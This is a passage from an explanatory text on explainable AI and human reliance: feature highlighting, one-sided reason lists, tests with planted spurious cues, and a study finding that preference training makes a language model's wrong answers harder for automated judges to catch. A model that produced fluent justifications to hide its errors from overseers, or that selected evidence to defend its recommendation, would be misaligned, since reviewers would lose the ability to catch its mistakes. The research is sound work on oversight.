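A reader who accepts answers that are 87.5% likely to be right will accept a wrong one about one time in eight. Whether this is a mistake depends on the standard. Outcome-graded reliance, like the error detection rate, counts every accepted error against the reader. Fok and Weld prefer a standard they call strategy-graded reliance, which depends only on whether the reader could expect the system to do better than they would.

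Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for the person to follow the system when unsure, but grading by outcome counts this as overreliance whenever the system is wrong.

The expectation can come from several kinds of information. A person who uses only the track record will always follow whichever party has been more accurate, which rules out complementary performance. Details of the case can help the person do better. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often fails there. The recommendation itself may also help. If a system rarely gives false positives, a person can accept its positive answers and examine only the negative ones. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation rarely adds anything to this information unless it supports verification.

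Strategy-grading is fairer to a person who made a reasonable choice and was unlucky. But it requires an experimenter to estimate how well the person would have done alone, and people misjudge this about themselves as well. The outcome-graded measure is still useful in experiments with planted errors, such as a false entry in a loan file, where a careful reader could have found the error before deciding.

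### Noticing that the model used a bad reason

People can also catch an error without verifying the answer. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend partly because of their race, a judge may distrust the prediction. The judge doesn't know whether the defendant will reoffend, but does know that race is a bad reason to predict it.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) proved in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that once a reader has seen the prediction, an explanation derived only from the model gives no further information about the model's errors unless the reader has some knowledge of the task. They imagine an alien who sorts news stories without understanding human language. If the model highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with sport, but cannot tell whether the connection is correct.

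Two kinds of knowledge can help a reader catch a model's error. A reader may know whether a feature, such as race, is relevant. A reader may also know how a feature should affect the outcome, and so distrust a model that treats more education as a sign of future crime.

Judging a model's reasons by intuition misleads people when their intuition is wrong. In one dataset of hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The word was a useful clue because the fakes came from crowdworkers writing about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who dismissed the clue because a city's name seems irrelevant to lying would have rejected good predictions.

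Fok and Weld add two problems. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, as the bank's model was when it relied on a recorded missed payment, so the reader doesn't notice the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a reader who spots that reason may reject the answer.

To see how much intuitions matter, Chacha Chen and colleagues asked 242 people to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants saw the person's age and education, along with a prediction and explanation from a made-up model. They agreed with the model 54% of the time when the features had their real names, and 71% of the time when the features were labeled "feature A" and "feature B", which left participants no basis for judging the explanation.

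Some participants believed that education mattered more than age and that income rose with both. They agreed with the model 91% of the time when its prediction and explanation both fitted these beliefs. Agreement fell only slightly, to 84%, when the model made the same predictions but its explanation contradicted these beliefs, for example by attributing a high income to someone being young. The experiment measured agreement, so it can't show whether this reaction would have helped participants catch real errors.

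In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) listened to 26 people think aloud as they predicted incomes or professions. Participants overrode the AI when they already had a strong opinion, when they disagreed with how it used a feature, or when they saw signs that it was unreliable on such cases. Feature attributions made them less accurate on cases where the AI was wrong. Some participants had been right on their own but deferred to the AI because they could find nothing wrong with the explanation. Others rejected a correct prediction because the weight of one feature seemed slightly wrong.

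An explanation that showed two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each, worked better. With these examples, participants were right about 71% of the time on both tasks, compared with 60–61% alone and 62.5% for the AI. In 23 decisions, the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. It was also wrong about the current case in all 23, and participants gave the right answer in 20 of them. The study was small and exploratory, and Valerie Chen and colleagues had deliberately included many cases where the AI was wrong. But unlike an explanation derived only from the model, the examples contained true answers.

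One result is harder to reconcile with the idea that people catch errors by noticing irrelevant features. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge reviews and showed them only the parts of the model's reasoning that they, or similar readers, would consider relevant. This should hide the irrelevant features that might help a reader spot an error, yet it reduced overreliance. Part of the benefit may have come from letting some participants say which features they considered relevant.

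### How well the theory fits the evidence

Fok and Weld compared their theory with 29 task results from 25 papers. Of these, 21 showed no complementary performance. They came from tasks such as predicting reoffending, detecting fake reviews and treating sepsis, and 17 of them involved some form of feature importance. Three more results were ambiguous, because people also achieved complementary performance with only the system's recommendation and confidence. The remaining five were positive, one from the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues and four from question-answering tasks. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations allowed verification in all five of these cases and in none of the other 24.

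Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the explanations, which may account for some of the apparently perfect fit. Some of their choices are debatable. They classified written rationales for logic questions as not allowing verification, although logic questions usually have demonstrable answers. For multiple-choice questions about long texts, they decided that interactive rationales allow verification but one-off rationales don't. The chance to ask follow-up questions may explain the difference, but someone who had seen only the two designs might not have predicted it. In a stronger test, outsiders would rate how easy each explanation is to check before anyone runs the experiment. The verifiable tasks would also need to be more varied, since four of the five positive results involved answering questions.

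The experiment with similar past cases, which is not among the 29 results, is also difficult for the theory to explain. Readers cannot verify one person's income from two other people's incomes, yet the examples led to complementary performance. Fok and Weld could say the examples allowed partial verification, since their theory allows for degrees. But if every explanation that helps counts as partly verifiable, no result could contradict the theory. Likelihood ratios could make the theory testable, because an experimenter can measure how often readers accept explanations when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

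An easy check helps only if it also bears on the question. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes an AI system that attempted 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, each of which requires inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. The system had to express its rule as a program, which anyone could run on the examples. It found a program that reproduced all the examples for 106 puzzles, but solved at most 68. Many rules can fit the same few examples, so a program can pass this check and still give the wrong answer on the new case.

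A person also has to use the results of a check well. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) considered a system that is more accurate than the person using it. They showed that, provided the person never changes an answer on which both agree, the two together are more accurate than the system alone only if the person overrides it rightly more often than wrongly.

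Campagner and colleagues found complementary performance in three of seven clinical datasets. In one of the other four, radiologists diagnosing knee injuries were right 202 times and wrong 238 times when they kept their own answer against the system's advice. They switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one only 21 times. Exposing the system's flaws would have done little for these radiologists, because they made far more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. An explanation that let them confirm the system's right answers, as a valid path confirms that a maze can be solved, might have helped them more.

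Complementary performance is a limited measure. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that nobody can calculate it until the true answers are known, and that even an inaccurate person and an inaccurate system can achieve it. It also doesn't account for the time and effort the improvement takes. If a loan officer needs an hour to check an explanation and half an hour to assess the application without one, the bank may reasonably prefer the officer to work alone, even if the officer would catch a few more errors with the explanation.

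## What a short list of factors leaves out: the theory of selective highlighting

Feature highlighting makes an explanation quicker to check by shortening it to a few factors. A loan officer can read "missed payment, job tenure, card balance" in a few seconds, but what the officer can conclude from that list depends on which factors were left out and why.

### Three kinds of omission

Some features are missing because the list is short. If the bank's model used 200 features, a list of three would leave out 197, and some of those would probably raise the estimated risk too. Each might have only a small effect, but many small effects can add up to more than a single large effect.

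The list leaves out other features because they count against the recommendation. The applicant's savings and permanent contract lowered the estimate by 11 points, so they don't help justify a refusal.

The model never received some facts, such as the bank's failure to send the transfer, so no rule for choosing among its inputs can show them to the user.

The officer often can't tell from the list why a feature is absent. Suppose a balanced version of the software highlights the three features with the largest scores in either direction, while a one-sided version highlights the three that raised the risk most. For this applicant, both show the missed payment (+15), the job tenure (+10) and the card balance (+8). A second applicant has the same three scores but also has savings worth −12 points and no permanent contract. The estimate is 41%, so the model still recommends refusal. The balanced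 version would show the savings instead of the card balance, while the one-sided version would show the same list as before.

An officer who knows that the software is balanced can conclude from the original list that no omitted feature moved the estimate by more than 8 points. If the software is one-sided, the officer can conclude only that no omitted feature added more than 8 points, and one may have subtracted more. A language model's rationale can have similar gaps, since it may omit a feature that changed the model's answer.

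### What a reader can infer from a selection

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models this problem mathematically. Each case X has d features and is drawn from a known distribution P. A highlighting policy σ is a rule that uses the whole case to pick a set I of at most k features, where k represents the reader's limited time and attention. The reader sees which features are in I and their values, X_I, estimates the values of the rest, and makes a decision. The designer wants the policy that leads the reader to the best decisions on average.

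Guo and Spiess compare two kinds of reader, both of whom know how common each combination of features is. A naive reader takes the displayed values at face value and ignores how the software chose them. After seeing the display, this reader's beliefs about the case are:

P(X | X_I)

A sophisticated reader also knows the policy, and asks which cases would have led it to choose these features:

P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I)

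Suppose there are three independent warning signs of default, each present in 10% of applications. The software can show only one, so it shows the lowest-numbered sign that is present. If it shows sign 2, a naive reader counts that sign and adds a 10% chance for each of the other two, which makes 1.2 expected signs. A sophisticated reader realises that the software would have shown sign 1 if it had been present, so only sign 3 is in doubt and the expected number is 1.1.

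| Display | Share of applications | Signs a naive reader expects | Signs a sophisticated reader expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 | 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sign 2 | 9% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Sign 3 | 8.1% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Nothing | 72.9% | 0.3 | 0 |

Over 1,000 applications, the sophisticated reader expects 300 signs, which is correct on average. The naive reader expects about 544. Most of the excess comes from the blank displays, for each of which the naive reader still expects 0.3 signs although there are none.

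The sophisticated reader's advantage depends on knowing the policy exactly. If the software failed to detect 30% of the signs that were present, about 9% of blank displays would omit at least one sign, and a reader who took a blank display as proof of safety would miss all of those signs. The participants in the prescribing experiment who seemed to treat the lack of a warning as reassurance may have made this mistake. Radiologists could make it too when screening software leaves a lesion unmarked.

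### Choosing features for each kind of reader

When features are independent and can only be present or absent, the best policy for naive readers is to highlight the biggest surprises, meaning the values furthest from their averages. If 2% of applicants have been bankrupt, it is worth showing a bankruptcy but not the absence of one, which the reader would have assumed anyway. A fixed list shows the same features for every applicant, so it has to favour features that are hard to guess in advance, such as one that half of applicants have. It would probably leave out bankruptcy, even for the few applicants who have been bankrupt.

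Highlighting surprises can reduce a reader's error much more than a fixed list does. For example, suppose there is a very large number of independent warning signs, each present in 10% of cases, and room to show 5% of them. By Guo and Spiess's formulas, a fixed list removes 5% of the reader's squared error in estimating the signs, while highlighting surprises removes 45% for naive readers and 50% for sophisticated ones.

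Finding the best policy for sophisticated readers is much harder, because the choice of feature also conveys information. If the display can show only one of d yes-or-no features, there are 2d + 1 possible displays, since it can show any feature as present or absent, or show nothing. The designer has to assign every possible case to one of these displays so that cases sharing a display call for similar decisions. Guo and Spiess proved that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as problems like the network colouring described earlier, even when k is 1. Their proof shows that an efficient method for solving it would also give an efficient way to divide any set of points into the two tightest possible clusters, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

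For naive readers, the designer can treat each case separately, try every permitted list and keep the best. If a list can include up to three of 43 features, there are 13,288 lists to try per case, which is easy for a computer. If it can include up to ten, there are more than 1.9 billion lists of exactly ten features alone, so designers need shortcuts. One is a greedy rule, which repeatedly adds the feature that helps most given those already chosen.

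A policy designed for sophisticated readers can also fail badly with naive ones. Suppose a case has two scores: A is 0 or 1, B is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally common. The software shows A when the total is odd and B when it is even. A sophisticated reader who sees that A is 0 knows the total is odd, so B must be 9. The same reasoning works for every display, so this reader always knows both scores. A naive reader who sees A guesses that B is 4.5, halfway between its two values, and has an average squared error of 10.25 across all cases. Always showing B would reduce that to 0.25. Replacing the 9 with larger odd numbers increases the naive reader's error under the original policy without limit.

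An explanation designed for naive readers can also tell sophisticated readers less than they could have learned. Suppose each score is either 0 or 9. A naive reader does best when the software always shows the same one, but a sophisticated reader could learn both if the software showed A when the scores were equal and B when they differed. Under the same policy, though, a sophisticated reader with accurate beliefs never does worse on average than a naive reader. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend that a designer who doesn't know the audience design for naive readers, which limits the worst outcome.

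### When showing more makes a reader less accurate

Additional true facts can mislead a naive reader. Suppose two warning signs never occur together. A third of applicants have only the first, a third have only the second, and a third have neither. A reader who knows nothing else about an applicant gives each sign a probability of one third. If the applicant has neither sign, the reader's squared errors add up to 2/9, or about 0.22.

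If the software reports that the first sign is absent, the reader correctly rules it out but raises the probability of the second sign to one half, which increases the squared error to 0.25. A sophisticated reader would avoid this if the software's policy were to report only signs that are present, since a blank display would then mean that both are absent. For the naive reader, the best solution is to show both facts, which removes the error completely. A greedy rule that stops as soon as the next fact would increase the error never shows both.

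Guo and Spiess also tested highlighting on American Housing Survey data for 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. They described each home by 44 characteristics, including its price, which the software could not show. A simulated naive reader saw some of the other 43 and estimated the rest, along with the price. Half of the loss came from errors about the price and half from errors about the other characteristics. The loss was scaled so that showing nothing gives a loss of 1.

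| Characteristics shown | Same list for every home | Biggest surprises for each home | Greedy choice for each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

With ten characteristics, the greedy choice had less than half the loss of the best fixed list in the table, and less loss than showing all 43. When Guo and Spiess had the greedy rule stop once another characteristic would increase the loss, it showed a median of 25 per home and had a loss of 0.13. They attribute the increase in loss from extra characteristics to weakly related ones, which can push the reader's estimate of the price in the wrong direction.

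A less encouraging explanation is that the greedy rule used the true price. At each step, it picked the characteristic that most reduced the actual loss for that home, which can't be calculated without that price. The 43 characteristics together explain only about half of the variation in prices, so showing all of them still leaves a loss of 0.24. The greedy rule could go below that by choosing characteristics that happened to lead the reader towards the true price. A real valuation tool or credit model doesn't have the right answer to use in this way.

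The surprise rule did not use the price, and it did worse than the fixed list at every length tested. Guo and Spiess point out that it also ignores how characteristics relate to each other, so it may show several that give much the same information. The exercise does not show how much each of these limitations contributed to the worse results. It does show that a well-chosen list for each home can be far better than a fixed one, but not how much of that gain would remain if the software had to estimate the price.

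Taking the selection into account improved a simulated sophisticated reader's estimates on artificial homes generated from the statistical model. On the real homes, with three characteristics chosen by the greedy rule, this reader's loss was 0.26, slightly worse than the naive reader's 0.25. The statistical model did not match real homes closely enough, so the sophisticated reader drew wrong conclusions from the software's choices.

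### Lists chosen to defend a recommendation

Guo and Spiess's main results assume that the designer and the reader want the same thing, that both know the true distribution of cases, and that the software gives no recommendation. They see an advantage in highlighting over free-form summaries because highlighted facts are real entries from the case, even if a language model chose them. But they acknowledge that a designer with a different goal could deceive the reader by leaving out the most relevant facts. A list of reasons for refusing a loan falls outside their main results because it shows the features that best support a recommendation rather than those that best inform the loan officer.

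Economists have studied this kind of selection as a game between a sender who chooses the evidence and a receiver who interprets it. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested the game with 414 students. A computer chose a red or yellow urn with equal probability. The letter A appeared on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% of those in the yellow urn. The other balls carried B, C or D, with D the strongest sign of a yellow urn. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one or three of them. Senders earned more when receivers thought a red urn was more likely, whatever its real colour, while receivers earned more for accurate estimates.

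Suppose the sender can show one ball and always shows an A if there is one. The table gives the likelihood ratio, calculated from the contents of the urns, as a measure of that A's value as evidence.

| Balls the sender can choose from | Chance of an A, red urn | Chance of an A, yellow urn | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the urn is red after seeing an A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10% | 4.5 | 82% |
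| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 1.0 | 50% |

The receiver sees the same genuine A in every row. When the sender has 50 balls to choose from, that A is nearly worthless as evidence, because a sender with a yellow urn almost always has one to show too.

Most senders in the experiment chose favourable balls. Receivers partly understood this selection, since they became more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from. Their estimates were still too high on average in all six versions of the game, even though they knew exactly how many balls the sender had seen, which loan officers usually don't. A minority of senders held back their A's when the urn was yellow, which made their messages more informative than the theory predicted. A program that always displays the strongest supporting features would not hold any of them back.

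These senders argue for the same conclusion every time, whereas a decision-support system lists reasons to refuse when the estimated risk is high and reasons to approve when it is low. The recommendation is therefore evidence, but the list may add very little to it. Suppose a model uses 20 independent features, each equally likely to count for or against an applicant. At least three features will favour refusal for 99.98% of applicants, and at least three will favour approval for the same percentage. Software that only has to find three supporting features can nearly always do so, even when the recommendation is wrong.

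Real systems select features this way. In an employment-service experiment reported in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024), counsellors who received a "high risk" assessment with an explanation saw only the six features that had most increased the risk.

Requiring a longer list would not necessarily help. Farina and colleagues consider a rule that forces senders to show as many balls as they are allowed. It would change little when senders have many balls to choose from, because senders in those versions already showed at least 95% of the number allowed. Similarly, requiring software to give four reasons would not stop it from choosing the four most one-sided ones.

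### Whether readers allow for what is missing

Several experiments suggest that many people are closer to the naive reader than to the sophisticated one. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke studied how people form beliefs when a source decides whether to share information based on its content. A substantial share of participants used the average of the information they saw as their estimate for all of it, including what they had not seen.

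Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave some participants the arguments for only one side of a legal dispute. Other participants, called jurors, saw both sides. The first group then predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who had seen both sides. An officer who reads only reasons for refusal is in much the same position. Misplaced confidence is a particular problem for checking, because a confident officer has less reason to open the file.

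*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) had earlier investigated whether such confidence could come from people looking for evidence that supports an answer they have chosen and disregarding evidence against it. A one-sided list could have a similar effect with less effort from the reader, because the software has already left out the contrary evidence.

People can also miss omissions when nobody is trying to persuade them. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, such as a car's fuel system and ignition system. In one test, car mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Some of them saw a tree with three main branches missing. They should have moved all the cases from those branches to "all other problems", but *Fault trees*, by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein,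 reports that people were "quite insensitive" to what had been left out. It also found that dividing one branch into two made that cause seem more important. Software that lists "missed payment" and "recent arrears" separately could therefore make a single problem seem more important than if it listed them together.

Experience with strategic senders does not necessarily make people suspicious of the right things. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had either one or two attributes they could reveal. Senders with two revealed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to be especially sceptical of a sender who revealed one attribute and withheld the other. The receivers did not become more sceptical.

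None of these participants were loan officers using the same software every day. With regular feedback, an officer might learn that the list always favours the recommendation. But even an officer who learns that savings never appear in a refusal has to look at the file to find out how much this applicant has saved.

### Salience and the weight of what people see

The naive reader in Guo and Spiess's model errs only in ignoring why features are missing. This reader gives each displayed feature the correct weight and replaces each missing one with a sensible estimate. Psychological research suggests that real readers also give too much weight to whatever stands out.

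In the 1970s, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske presented evidence that people often attribute an event to its most prominent plausible cause instead of weighing several possible causes. In one of their experiments, observers watched a conversation from different seats and tended to think the person they were facing had more influence on how it went. *Illusory causation* (2002) describes this over-attribution as robust and reports four further studies, which supported the idea that a person's literal point of view affects how they perceive the information before they consciously judge it. If so, warning officers about the effect may not be enough to remove it.

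Wan and colleagues argue that explanations, such as red text on a screen, can draw a person's attention to a few features and away from others they would have considered, in a similar way to a face across a table. An officer might then attribute much more of the risk to the missed payment than the model did.

A model from survey research suggests how a short list could inflate the importance of each item. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between imaginary options, such as two political candidates, described by a few attributes. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, model a person's judgement as a weighted sum of these attributes, with weights that add up to 1. Someone who would normally consider five attributes equally gives each a weight of 0.2. If the survey mentions only two and the person considers nothing else, each gets 0.5. Changing one of them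 then affects the choice two and a half times as much.

Fu and Li tested this using existing surveys and new experiments. As their model predicts, the effect of an attribute shrank or even reversed when people saw more attributes. They also cite earlier research in which voters punished corruption in a survey experiment but did nothing when they received the same information about their own mayor. They attribute the difference to the many considerations in real decisions that a short description leaves out, though other differences between a survey and an election could also have contributed.

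In the loan example, these ways of reading lead to different estimates. Suppose the screen shows the starting risk of 20% and the points for the three highlighted features, but not the final estimate. An officer who considers only those features adds their 33 points to the starting risk and gets 53%. A naive reader in Guo and Spiess's sense also allows for typical values of the missing features. In the invented averages used earlier, savings and a permanent contract lowered the risk by 4 and 3 points, so this reader gets 46%. The model's actual estimate was 42%, just above the threshold.

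Adding the line "all other features: −11 points" to the screen would let either reader calculate 42%. It would not show which features made up the 11 points, or whether the officer should trust them. If the missed payment's prominence was the problem, the officer would still give it too much weight. The failed transfer would still be missing, because the line covers only the model's inputs. To discover the transfer, the officer needs a reason to open the bank statement. A red "missed payment" could provide one if the officer questioned whether the entry was true rather than accepting it as a reason for refusal.

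## Tests without human readers: planted faults and automated judges

An explanation can help a reader catch an error only if it contains some sign of that error. Researchers can test for this without human readers by creating a model or an answer with a known error, generating an explanation and checking whether it contains such a sign. A missing sign counts heavily against the explanation. Even when the sign is present, a busy reader might overlook it, misread it or accept the output anyway.

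### Planting a fault in the training data

Nobody knows exactly why a large neural network gives a particular answer, so researchers usually have nothing to check an explanation against. To get around this, they can deliberately give the model a fault by adding a spurious cue to its training data. The cue is a detail that appears alongside the right answer in that data but has no real connection to it. The model learns to rely on the cue, and a useful explanation should reveal this.

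In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on photographs in which they had placed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The classifier told empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. Feature attributions, drawn as heat maps over the photographs, emphasised the background.

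Wrong labels showed up much less clearly in the heat maps. The researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, then compared two heat maps for the same image, one from a model trained with the correct label and one from a model trained with the wrong label. The maps scored between 0.73 and 0.99 on a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, and those can be the same whether the label is right or wrong.

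The study also included 54 people who acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Their median ratings were 3 or 4 out of 5 for sound models and 2 or 3 for models that relied on the background. Most said the heat map had not highlighted what they expected, yet some still recommended the faulty model. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because they could see the predictions were wrong.

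### Cues that nobody is looking for

Auditors seldom know in advance which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. They classed a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image switched its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time.

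The table shows how closely heat maps for images with the tag resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. All four methods are forms of feature attribution.

| Method | X-rays of hands, faulty model | X-rays of hands, sound model | Dog photographs, faulty model | Dog photographs, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
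| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but also when the model didn't, and in the dog photographs the difference was small. A highlight that appears almost as often for sound models as for faulty ones has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so an auditor learns little from it. The blurred background was even harder to detect with these methods, including when the researchers knew it was there.

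Auditors may also have only images without the cue. On X-rays without the tag, heat maps from the faulty and sound models had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat scores below 0.4 as weak similarity, so most of the maps did differ. They still concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. An auditor with only one model would have no second map for comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

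In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a model for use. Those who had not been warned about spurious cues did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they saw. Among those who had been warned, only users of a method called TCAV clearly rejected them. TCAV measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag", so it can confirm a suspicion but not suggest one. An auditor at the fictional bank who already suspected that parental leave was resetting people's job tenure could use TCAV to test for it, but seeing "job tenure" in red on file after file would probably not have raised that suspicion.

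*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues and argued that some may do so after all.

### Highlights that follow the image instead of the model

In 2019, researchers noticed that heat maps for a model that recognised horses highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared mostly on pictures of one class, and the model had learned to use it. The finding is a well-known success story for feature attribution. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the heat maps would have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not used it.

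They trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the informative version, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the uninformative version, it appeared on half of each, and the plain version had no watermarks. Models trained on the informative version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. They scored 0.92 on similar pictures, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.79 once the watermark no longer indicated a dog.

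Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance per pixel, whether the model was trained on the informative or the uninformative version. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while the version used in training explained only 2% to 3%. The methods gave the watermark even more importance when the model was trained on plain pictures. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, produced similar maps.

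Some of this importance may reflect what the models computed. A watermark could disturb a model that has never seen one, and the models trained on plain pictures performed slightly worse on watermarked ones. A model trained on uninformative watermarks might use those pixels to infer what the animal underneath looks like. In either case the highlight would be faithful, but an auditor still couldn't tell from it whether the model had a fault.

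Feature attribution also has limits when the input is a loan file rather than an image. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and if the model just adds up its features, each feature's score depends on that feature alone. Shapley values have both properties.

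Suppose two credit models each add 10 points of risk for an applicant with seven months in a job, and 5 points for the average applicant. Job tenure's score is then 10 − 5 = 5 in both. One model applies the same penalty to anyone with less than a year in the job, while the other drops it at eight months. If the payslip is a month out of date, the officer can't tell from the score whether that matters.

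Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, users of such scores generally cannot do better than random guessing at whether a small change in a feature would change the output. The proof concerns the worst case and doesn't apply to linear models, but they also found failures in tests on eight standard datasets. They recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature and running the model again. Three such runs could produce the sentence in the bank's checking explanation, "If any one of the first three entries is wrong, the estimate falls below the cut-off."

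Other recent work moves away from heat maps of single cases. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model learned to recognise sheep by a patch that researchers had added to the training pictures, and then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heat map of such a mistake highlighted the sheep. Only a method that traced the prediction back to the training pictures could reveal the cause. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and compares the rankings of several models over a whole dataset.

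*Hide and Seek* (2026) measures the importance of recognisable concepts instead of pixels. As researchers planted a shortcut in more of the training images, the importance the method gave to real concepts fell along with the model's accuracy on images without the shortcut. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Lee (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built models with known internal workings, such as features that cancel each other out, so that developers can test attribution methods on one behaviour at a time. These methods may help an auditor who has the training data or several models to compare, but a loan officer reviewing one file has neither.

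### Balanced verifiability

Written rationales have no ideal heat map to compare with, so Zhu and colleagues used language models in place of readers. The model judges whether the answer to a question is correct, first without and then with the justification that accompanied the answer. Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the answer is actually correct and whether the model first judged it correct. The results in the last column of the table are invented.

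| Cell | Answer | Verdict without the justification | Share judged correctly with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-spot error | Wrong | Accepted | 0.50 |
| Easy-to-spot error | Wrong | Rejected | 0.90 |
| Hard-to-confirm answer | Right | Rejected | 0.80 |
| Easy-to-confirm answer | Right | Accepted | 0.95 |

Balanced verifiability is the plain average of the four shares:

(0.50 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.95) ÷ 4 = 0.7875, or about 0.79

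Suppose 100 answers fall into the four cells as 6, 4, 10 and 80. The judge then gets 3 + 3.6 + 8 + 76 = 90.6 of them right, an accuracy of 91%, although it misses half of the hard-to-spot errors. A judge that ignored the justification and repeated its first verdict would score 0, 1, 0 and 1 in the four cells, for an average of 0.5.

### More accurate models and less visible errors

Zhu and colleagues tested two small open models at each stage of their training, using 200 questions from each of several benchmarks and three automated judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows the results for one of the models, Tulu3.1-8B, on school arithmetic problems.

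| Training stage | Answers correct | Hard-to-spot errors | Easy-to-spot errors | Hard-to-confirm answers | Easy-to-confirm answers | Balanced verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.324 | 0.703 | 0.897 | 0.633 | 0.716 | 0.737 |
| After fine-tuning on examples | 0.659 | 0.717 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.854 |
| After preference training | 0.822 | 0.602 | 0.824 | 0.889 | 0.977 | 0.823 |
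| Final model | 0.882 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.897 | 0.974 | 0.839 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training greatly improves accuracy but does not consistently improve verifiability. That is a little too strong, because balanced verifiability did rise between the base model and the final one. But the gain came entirely from the judges becoming better at confirming right answers, while they became worse at catching wrong ones.

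The sharpest drop followed preference training, which adjusts a model towards responses that raters prefer. The score for hard-to-spot errors fell from 0.717 to 0.602. The researchers compared scores before and after this training for two models on four benchmarks. The score for easy-to-spot errors fell in all eight comparisons, and the score for hard-to-spot errors fell in six.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent, including the wrong ones, and so removes cues that could have revealed an error. Alternatively, the errors themselves may have changed. The model got 34% of the problems wrong before preference training and 18% after it, and the problems it still got wrong may have been those where mistakes are hardest to see. Sorting errors by the judge's first verdict only partly controls for this. A cleaner test would compare fluent and clumsy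 justifications for the same wrong answer.

Among seven models of different strengths, the more accurate ones tended to have lower balanced verifiability. Some of these scores are based on very few errors. DeepSeek-V3 got about 3 of the 200 competition mathematics problems wrong, and two of the scores depend on those 3. The results for general knowledge questions are more reliable because DeepSeek-V3 got about 33 of them wrong. On these questions, the judges caught only 5% of its hard-to-spot errors, compared with 32% to 48% for the three weakest models.

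Llama 4 Maverick is an exception. It answered 90% of the competition problems correctly, and its balanced verifiability on them, 0.833, was the highest of all seven models. The judges were small, cheap models, so part of the pattern may be that weaker judges struggle to catch a stronger model's mistakes, as many human readers would.

### Rewriting the justification

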